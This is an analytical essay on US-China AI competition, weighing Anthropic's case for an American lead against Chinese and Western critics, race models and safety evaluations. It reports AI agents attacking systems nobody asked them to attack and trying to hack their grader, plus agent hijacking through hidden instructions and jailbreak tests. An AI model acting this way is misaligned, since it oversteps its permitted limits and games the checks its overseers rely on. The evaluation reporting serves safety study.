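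It is also unclear how much power China gains when foreigners use its open models. Airbnb, often cited as a big American company that relies on Qwen, told CNBC that its use of Chinese models is "limited" and runs only through American providers, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. Beijing cannot switch off a model that someone has already downloaded, and a company that runs one on its own servers does not have to send data to China. Ding makes a related point about Anthropic's division of the world into American and Chinese AI. The American search company Perplexity offers its customers a model from Moonshot, and once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that was further trained to remove censorship.

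China would gain much more influence if other countries also depended on its data centres and chips, as they do in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario. Open models may encourage this dependence because they give Chinese chipmakers a common target to design for (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). But downloads of these models alone do not show that other countries are coming to depend on Chinese data centres and chips.

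### Whether armies can use new models in weeks

Anthropic bases its claim that a government can deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years" on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding replies that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones, and that engineers must still solve many problems before armies can use AI drones in large numbers.

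Anthropic and Ding disagree partly because Anthropic is talking about the first time an army uses a capability, while Ding's history is mostly about when its use becomes widespread. An army that already has thousands of drones might well install better software in weeks, but it would need longer to buy a new kind of drone, train people to operate it and work out tactics. Ukraine is also an unusual case, because a country fighting for survival will accept risks that a peacetime army would not.

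Some military work needs very little new equipment. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, has examined whether models can do the job of a "targeter" in an intelligence agency. Targeters identify a person, vehicle or facility and locate it. This has always taken a lot of labour, much of it analysis that software could speed up. A timescale of weeks seems more plausible for this work than for a drone swarm, though an agency would still have to decide how far to trust the results.

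Anthropic also says that the People's Liberation Army is already buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that it uses to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support offensive hacking. If so, the Chinese military can get commercial models without much difficulty. But Anthropic does not say how many units have them, how well they work or how long they took to set up, so the example is only weak evidence that adoption takes "weeks". The example also shows that the army finds models behind the frontier useful. An American lead of a year or two would delay the army's access to better models, but it would keep the ones it already has.

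### If a Chinese developer had built Mythos first

Cyber operations are the strongest example for Anthropic's argument, because a small team can use a new model without waiting for the rest of the military to change. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack roughly 30 organisations, and the model did about 80% of the work, according to UnHerd (2026). The attackers did not need decades to adapt, but they used an American model, so America's lead in AI did not protect their targets.

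Anthropic warns that if a Chinese developer had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding grants this "some validity", because Chinese reporting rules might require a developer to tell the government about software vulnerabilities its model found. But he cites a study that found the rules vague about who must report and which flaws are serious enough to report. According to the study, the responsible ministry may not be able to handle the number of reports the rules seem to require, and Chinese researchers still contribute to public disclosures.

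This reply is not very reassuring. The Party has other ways to get access to a Chinese company's model, and a vague law may give officials more room to demand it. Chinese policy has also moved closer to what Anthropic's paper describes since May. Cheung and Wang wrote in August that Beijing was moving toward a system in which developers could freely release models with basic capabilities, but would have to submit frontier capabilities to a security review and would keep the most sensitive models inside China. Officials would then probably learn about a Chinese equivalent of Mythos before the public did.

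Ding's other reply is that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. He sees Mythos's use by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as a warning, but also as evidence that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly secure. That is reasonable for Firefox, which has skilled developers and had early access to the model. But many other organisations are slow to install security fixes, even those written by someone else.

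The delay matters more now. Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours, down from weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* finds that attackers and defenders can both automate the search for flaws, and warns of wider harm if repairs cannot keep up. Ding's own theory should make him worry about this, because repairing the software at every hospital and power company is slow, while a hacking team needs to adopt the technology only once.

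But the advantage of first access would probably not last long. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, as Hedlin (2026) reported in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Most of the capable open models are Chinese. A few months is still long enough to break into important networks and leave a way back in. It also gives defenders little time to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities, whichever country had them first. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy adds that weaker models have outperformed stronger ones when built into specialised systems, so a lead in models does not guarantee a lead in hacking.

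### Whether AI that builds AI would break the pattern

A reader commented under Ding's post that Ding had not taken seriously the possibility of AI improving massively in a short time. This is the best reply to the historical argument. Electricity could not redesign a factory or train an electrician, but an AI system that can do skilled work might write the software a company needs to use it, teach the staff and suggest how to reorganise the office. AI might therefore supply some of the complementary changes that took decades with earlier technologies.

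AI has been improving quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take 12 hours. At that rate, task length doubles every four months. Anthropic expected AI to manage tasks of several days in 2026 and tasks of weeks in 2027. By December 2026 the best models could often complete a day or more of skilled programming, so progress has at least stayed close to that forecast.

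Ding briefly considered AI that speeds up its own development. He pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing the conditions in which the AI agents worked. Ding argues that if three engineers had to change so much, an economy or an army will need a long time to adapt. But the example also supports the opposing view, since the team adapted and built the product.

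How much better AI speeds up adoption depends on what causes the delay. It could reduce the time that organisations lose to writing software or learning a new skill. It would do less about an admiral who does not want to give up authority, a ministry that buys equipment on a five-year cycle, or a factory that cannot make enough drones. Fast progress in models might even widen the gap between what AI can do and what armies use it for. Ding's historical pattern will therefore probably last longest where people have to build things or give up power, and break first in software and cyber operations.

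### What would count for each view

Ding's view would gain support if models kept improving quickly for several years while productivity and military practice changed little. Recent surveys would also support it if they showed Chinese companies still using AI much less than American ones, despite having models nearly as good. Other supporting evidence would be that military trials of AI did not lead to regular use, or that its most useful military applications were in planning, maintenance and supply.

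Anthropic's view would gain support if an armed force adopted a new model's abilities across many units within months of its release and this changed the result of a conflict. A single demonstration would not be enough. In cyber security, the evidence depends on how quickly organisations repair flaws compared with how quickly attackers exploit them. If a country with a better model could repeatedly break into well-defended networks, and its rivals could not do the same or keep it out, even a lead of a few months would matter a great deal.

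The best evidence for Chan's view would show that foreign customers depend on Chinese AI. Token counts and downloads show that developers like cheap models, but stronger evidence would be foreign governments and large companies signing long contracts for Chinese data centres, choosing Chinese chips to run Chinese models, and finding it expensive to leave. The view would also need evidence that AI and robots were raising factory output in China beyond the few companies Beijing has chosen to support.

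## How China's government, press and researchers have answered

Ding and Chan questioned Anthropic's account of how AI makes a country powerful, but the company's Chinese critics have mostly questioned why an American company is asking for these policies and how it can expect China's cooperation while it does. Among these critics, ministries and state newspapers give the official view, academics usually comment when those newspapers call them, and a DeepSeek engineer wrote on his own blog. Executives at Chinese AI companies have said much more about chips than about Anthropic.

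### The reply in June

Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, answered the paper on 10 June. Its reporters complained about the timing and wrote that advising Washington on how to contain China was outside Anthropic's "lane", since it is a technology company and not a think tank. They also noted its job advertisements for geopolitical analysts, one of which offered up to $295,000 a year.

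The reporters saw a commercial aim behind each part of the paper. In their view, Anthropic made its own technology look better by describing Chinese AI as dependent on American chips and distillation, used political power against its competitors by asking for restrictions, and would profit directly if the US government promoted American AI abroad. They attributed all this to anxiety about price, citing a comparison by the American company Morph in which generating 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as with OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. They advised Anthropic to charge less.

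The complaint that Anthropic overstepped a company's role is weak, because companies routinely lobby governments and Nvidia had been lobbying for the opposite policy. The complaint about price is stronger, and academics raised it again in September. The reporters also set aside "the merits of these proposals", so they never said whether Chinese developers depend on American chips.

### Cooperation and containment

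Amodei repeated the requests on 12 September in his essay calling for slower AI development. This time the official reply came two days later, when Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

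It is less clear whether the commerce ministry responded to the essay. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But ABC News reported that the foreign ministry was responding to the essay, while the commerce ministry was responding to a US government advisory that had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation a few days earlier. The commerce ministry called those accusations groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the US of seeking a monopoly. The "hegemony" remark may also have been about the advisory.

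Global Times also interviewed three researchers for a report that People's Daily ran as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, thought Amodei was contradicting himself. Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation, yet he wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models, and says openly that the aim is to widen America's lead.

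Countries can negotiate with a rival while restricting its access to technology. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while the US and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviets, and in May the US and China agreed to resume talks on AI governance with the chip controls still in place. Chinese officials don't deny that AI is dangerous, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage its security risks.

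A more serious, practical difficulty is that China would presumably want something in return for slowing down, most obviously chips, which Amodei does not want to give. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told reporters that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety looks like if the US is also restricting China's access to compute.

### A DeepSeek engineer's case for open models

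The angriest reply came from Liu Shengyu, who works at the model developer DeepSeek on kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run fast on a chip. His blog post of 13 September went viral in China, and Zhang (2026) translated parts of it for ChinaTalk in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. He keeps working on AI because other companies would build the same models without him and end his career anyway. He sees the future as either communism, in which everyone lives much better, or something like the video game Cyberpunk 2077, in which a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI.

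Liu thinks a world in which Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever would be the second kind, and he compared the danger to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. To prevent this, he wants to supply the best AI to everyone, openly and cheaply, which is why he has stayed at DeepSeek. Zhang called the Hitler comparison abhorrent but thought Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to what Amodei says about China. Readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported Liu. DeepSeek did not endorse the post but had not asked him to remove it.

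Liu and Amodei both worry about a small group having sole control of very powerful AI. Amodei fears the Chinese Communist Party most, while Liu fears an American company. Anthropic's preferred scenario gives Liu some grounds for this fear, because in it a small number of developers, all American, lead the world in 2028. Anthropic would leave responsibility for the rules to democratically elected governments, but Liu can't vote in their elections.

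His remedy also has problems. Open models stay open only while companies choose to release them and Beijing allows it. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary, and Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. And Liu stopped describing the communist future because he was worried about the censors, a small example of the kind of control that Anthropic wants to keep away from the best AI.

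Zhang thinks many Chinese readers misjudge how sincere Amodei is. At a machine learning conference in Seoul last summer, she explained his case for a democratic lead to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. He was baffled that Amodei had no other motive. She writes that political analysts in Beijing tend to look for the explanation in balance sheets and opinion polls. Chinese engineers had assumed that Americans shared their hopes for technology, and they are now furious to find that some Americans believe they are fighting a new Cold War.

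### Whether Anthropic is protecting its business

Two of the researchers quoted in the Global Times report pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and popularity with developers, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect the company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan runs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei. He argued that if people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which makes it more important to policymakers, harder to compete with and more valuable to investors. He added that people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

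Some Americans say similar things. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. Global Times also counted The Atlantic among the doubters, though the lines it quoted mostly describe what other people would say about the essay.

Anthropic stands to gain commercially. Cheaper Chinese models put pressure on its prices, as Lindy's move to DeepSeek showed. American developers might buy the chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China. Anthropic also priced its stock-market listing in November, and Fortune expected the listing to make the average employee worth over $40 million. Investors will pay more for the shares if they expect less competition.

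But Chinese developers are not yet taking much of Anthropic's revenue. Alibaba's AI lab and applications brought in 4.4 billion yuan (about $620 million) in the third quarter of 2026 and lost 10.5 billion yuan, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $17 billion, Fortune reported from the company's securities filing. The Alibaba figure leaves out most of what its cloud business earns from AI, so the real gap is smaller, though still large.

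In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they are based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Giving up that revenue is some evidence that Anthropic believes its own argument, but it is not conclusive, because the rule also keeps Claude away from Anthropic's competitors.

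Anthropic's commercial motive is real, though probably not its only one, and it doesn't determine whether Anthropic is right. Huang profits from selling chips to China, and his arguments for selling them could still be correct. A motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, especially when outsiders cannot see the evidence. For example, Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts comes from its own records, but anyone can test a Chinese model or estimate how many chips Huawei makes.

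Anthropic also appeals to motive when it discounts what Chinese officials say about export controls and cites Chinese AI executives instead. One executive, unnamed in the paper, described the effect of supplying American chips to China as "huge, really huge".

### What Chinese executives say about chips

Several leading figures in Chinese AI discussed US-China AI competition at a Beijing conference in January, four months before the paper. ChinaTalk translated their remarks in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The speakers were addressing a Chinese audience, so they had little reason to tailor their remarks to Washington.

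Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave the account closest to Anthropic's. He thought the US might have ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. He said American companies put a huge amount of it into research on next-generation models, while his team used most of its compute just to meet existing commitments. He put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years at 20%, and called that very optimistic. He also thought scarcity might force Chinese developers to be inventive, for instance by designing models and chips together.

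The others put less weight on chips. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned that the gap with America might be widening because the best American models are closed, so successes with open models can make Chinese developers feel further ahead than they are. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, thought China's chances were quite high. He named chipmaking as a main bottleneck, particularly lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon. But he thought the shortage of people in China willing to take risks on unproven ideas mattered more.

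Executives were blunter in November, after the US restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that "it sets everyone back in China" (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). He also called the rules "unfortunate" and said Tencent's next model would take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Tencent had been releasing a major version of its Hunyuan model about every two months, so outsiders will see whether its releases slow down.

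Lau's colleague James Mitchell was more relaxed about inference. He said Tencent could now run its models very effectively on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips, according to *小微日活3000万*, a commentary on the company's results by 卫夕指北 (2026). Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reported that Lau expected domestic suppliers to catch up.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave investors a similarly mixed message a day later. 饶 reported that Wu said Alibaba might cut its long-term targets for computing capacity and that he expected its cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45% next year, after growth of 53% in the latest quarter. On the same call, Wu said domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

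These executives also have motives. New American rules are a convenient excuse for a late model, and Wu has a reason to praise Alibaba's chips because the company sells cloud services that run on them. Still, executives have reason to avoid telling shareholders that a product will be late, and Lau and Wu both admitted that the rules would hurt. Anthropic is right that people who run Chinese AI companies consider the chip shortage a serious problem, above all for training. It goes too far if it means that they agree chips are China's main constraint, since Yao put something else first.

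The Chinese government doesn't always side with its companies on access to foreign chips, and part of the chip shortage is its own choice. It has urged them to use Chinese chips, and it withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite.

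## Whether an American lead makes AI safer

For readers who mainly worry that AI will do great damage no matter who builds it, the most important claim in Anthropic's paper is that a large American lead would make AI safer. The disputes over motives and chips matter less to them.

Anthropic expects a close race to push companies and governments into skipping precautions. It thinks a large American lead would give them time to take those precautions, and would give the US government leverage in safety talks with China.

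The opposing view is that trying to get a large lead is itself the danger, and that holding China back makes it harder to agree with Beijing on anything.

### The case against racing

People who favour racing often see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the US and China would both be better off if both went slowly than if both raced. But both race, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing lets a country get ahead of a slow rival or keep up with a fast one.

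The philosophy paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this misjudges the payoffs of racing to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). A country that races gives up some caution for speed, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would harm it too. Winning may also benefit it less than it expects, and racing makes the other side more likely to race. If these drawbacks are large enough, racing is a bad choice even for a country that cares only about itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

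Anthropic itself gives Chinese leaders a reason to hurry by calling 2026 a "breakaway opportunity for American AI." It would presumably answer that they need no encouragement, since it says Beijing has already put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. But if Kyle Chan is right that Beijing cares more about getting AI widely used than about having the most powerful models, an American sprint could draw China into a race it had not fully entered.

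Fear of disaster may not be enough to stop a race once it has begun. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a failure harms everyone. In the model, the players race however big the possible disaster is. Holding back gives a player little protection, because it would suffer the same disaster if its rival caused it.

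### A model of the race

The best-known model of the problem supports part of Anthropic's argument. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. It works like this:

- Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins.
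- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. So it has no reason to overtake unless *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is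 at least *e*.

Some made-up numbers show what this means for a policy of widening the lead:

| | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (Δ/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Larger lead, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Larger lead, twice the enmity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Increasing the lead by 50% halves the chance of disaster if nothing else changes. If the same policy also doubles the enmity, the world becomes more dangerous than before. In general, a policy makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead proportionally more than the enmity.

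So Anthropic is right that, other things being equal, a bigger lead is safer. Its critics can reply that other things won't be equal if America gets the lead by restricting China's access to chips, because the restrictions may make China more hostile. The calculation uses the second team's enmity, which here means how bad an American victory would look from China. To Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, it evidently looks very bad. Nobody has measured how much the controls add to this hostility, and some of it would exist without them.

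Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster usually becomes more likely with more teams and, more surprisingly, with more information. Suppose two teams with maximum enmity draw their capabilities at random from between 0 and 0.5. The chance of disaster is 75% if nobody knows how capable any team is, and 83% if everybody knows. With five teams, the figures are 90% and 92%. This result counts against governments publishing careful estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

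Sharing the prize can also make the leader safer without increasing its lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a promise by every developer to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad. Suppose the winner in the last row of the table gave away half of its prize, and the loser valued the gift as much as winning that half itself. The effective enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the leader's safety would rise to 0.75. Bova and colleagues had companies in mind, but a credible American promise to share the benefits of AI with China would have the same effect in the model.

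### What the model leaves out

The model's most important simplification here is that it would have to treat each country as a single team. In the model, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, all the frontier developers are American, so the second team would be another American company. A two-year lead over China would then not directly reduce the pressure on Anthropic from OpenAI or Google.

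Anthropic's argument is stronger when applied to governments. If no Chinese developer were close behind, Washington could make every American company slow down at once without fearing that China would overtake them. This is probably the best reason to think a national lead would make AI safer, but the benefit depends on the government acting.

The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But a developer two years behind could still release dangerous AI, and anyone could use it if the developer published the weights. An American lead would delay that release and give others time to prepare, but would not prevent it.

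Finally, each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once. In a longer contest, China could respond to a growing American lead by spending more, stealing more or taking more risks. Anthropic itself says the competition has no finish line, so a model that assumes one fits it poorly. Nearly a decade after Armstrong and colleagues' paper, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) observed that researchers had still not adequately studied how a state's position in such a race affects the risks it takes.

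### How careful Chinese developers are

The case for an American lead is stronger if Chinese developers take fewer precautions, because it then matters more who builds a dangerous model first. Anthropic says that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The paper doesn't list the 13 developers or explain how it chose them. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results.

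But that same year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy in other countries too. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab did better, publishing a strategy for reducing risks and the results of its own tests for frontier risks.

Anthropic's paper draws on a September 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Its testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request that gets around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation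 of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it was working on. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those based on frontier American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords.

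The difference is too large to dismiss, but it is limited evidence about Chinese developers in general. It covers one company, whose models are now old. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights instead of using the company's online service, so the test would have missed any extra filters on that service. It did fairly test what someone who downloads the model gets. The US government also had an interest in the result, and the commerce secretary announced it by saying that "American AI dominates".

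Anthropic cited an independent April 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to show that the problem had continued. Anthropic says the model failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

Results since the paper came out have been more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) evaluated a model from the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The testers gave the model 30 requests for help with clearly malicious or unauthorised cyberattacks. It refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on part of the Chrome browser without any openly malicious purpose.

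GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded, though closed American models withstood more of CAISI's custom attacks. GLM-5.2 did worse on biology, where it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

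Two weeks later the British and American testing bodies published a joint preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The testers used only a few benchmarks, and they switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do. The results therefore show K3's safeguards were weak, but they don't measure how much better the American ones were.

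For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking. But the method suits open-weight models, because users can remove a model's habit of refusing fairly easily, while restoring knowledge it never learned takes more training. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI put "Kimi curbs cyber offense" in the headline of one of its briefings.

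Those briefings, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, suggest that others in China are paying more attention too. They report that ByteDance has a new safety department, that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and that China's AI regulator has warned about loss of control and about AI's uses in biology. A state think tank found in late 2025 that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse (*AI Safety in China #24*). The think tank added frontier risks to its standard safety benchmark in February (*AI Safety in China #26*). In May, Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

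Anthropic is therefore right that the Chinese models in these tests usually had weaker safeguards than American ones, but the gap varies a lot by company and type of risk. Outsiders also know less about the gap than they could. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the government kept the results internal for months.

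None of this shows that restricting chips would make Chinese developers more careful. It might make them less careful, because safety tests also need compute. Lin Junyang's team at Alibaba, for example, had little compute to spare.

### What American developers have done with the lead they have

American developers were already ahead when Anthropic wrote its paper, so their recent behaviour is some guide to how they would use a bigger lead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. The institute praised Anthropic for its transparency and comparatively detailed framework, but told the company to reverse a change in version 3.0 of its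 safety policy.

Amodei has described a more alarming failure involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading their work. Amodei wrote in September that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Anthropic could argue that these companies were only months ahead and that a longer lead would relieve the pressure of a close race. It may be right, but American companies would still be competing for customers and investors if China were two years behind, and in the same essay Amodei blamed commercial incentives for making the risks more acute.

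### Amodei's call to slow down

In the September essay, Amodei called on the whole industry to start taking the breathing room that Anthropic had hoped a lead would provide. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly building their successors. He also worried that in six to twelve months a swarm like the one in the OpenAI incident could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

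Amodei thought proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. He compared research on those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
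2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone is complying.

America's lead doesn't relieve the pressure between American companies, as the race model shows. The second step addresses this problem. In November Amodei proposed putting these limits into law. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and provide for pacing frontier AI development more generally.

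At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. One company can't achieve much this way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

Some critics think Anthropic is contradicting itself by warning about a race while trying to win one. In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding, who doubts that a big lead would make AI safer, compares the company's confidence in its beliefs to religious dogma. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to the idea that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins, and argues that this zero-sum thinking is a mistake. Amodei partly agrees with the critics. He wrote in November that Anthropic has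 more influence over other companies when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the influence has been worth the acceleration, which is hard for anyone outside the company to check.

The opposite objection is that slowing down would help China. If Chinese models are only months behind, American companies that slow down for a year could lose their lead. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. If he is right, the third step of Amodei's plan would fail and only the democracies would slow down.

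Amodei's answer to both complaints is to keep the export controls. If the controls slow China down, American developers can slow down too and still stay ahead. Export controls and pacing are therefore consistent, provided that the controls work and American companies use the extra time for safety work.

The extra year or two that Amodei wants is about as long as the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes America can have in 2028. But the swarm he fears could exist by the middle of 2027, so American developers would need to slow down before they had most of the lead that was supposed to make slowing down safe. They would have to either accept a smaller lead or persuade China to slow down too.

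### Talking to Beijing while restricting its chips

China has objected to the export controls in safety talks before. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave American proposals for talks "a cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about the controls. It later agreed because it decided that the world expected the two countries to lead and that it had little to lose by talking. When the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and the meeting achieved little.

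The two governments then had no direct engagement on AI safety for two years, until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue (Concordia AI, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). In September their economic officials met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

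Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and said they would hold the next round of their dialogue by the end of November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likened the channel to a nuclear hotline, and Amodei welcomed it. The channel is a modest step. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had not produced a formal AI agreement.

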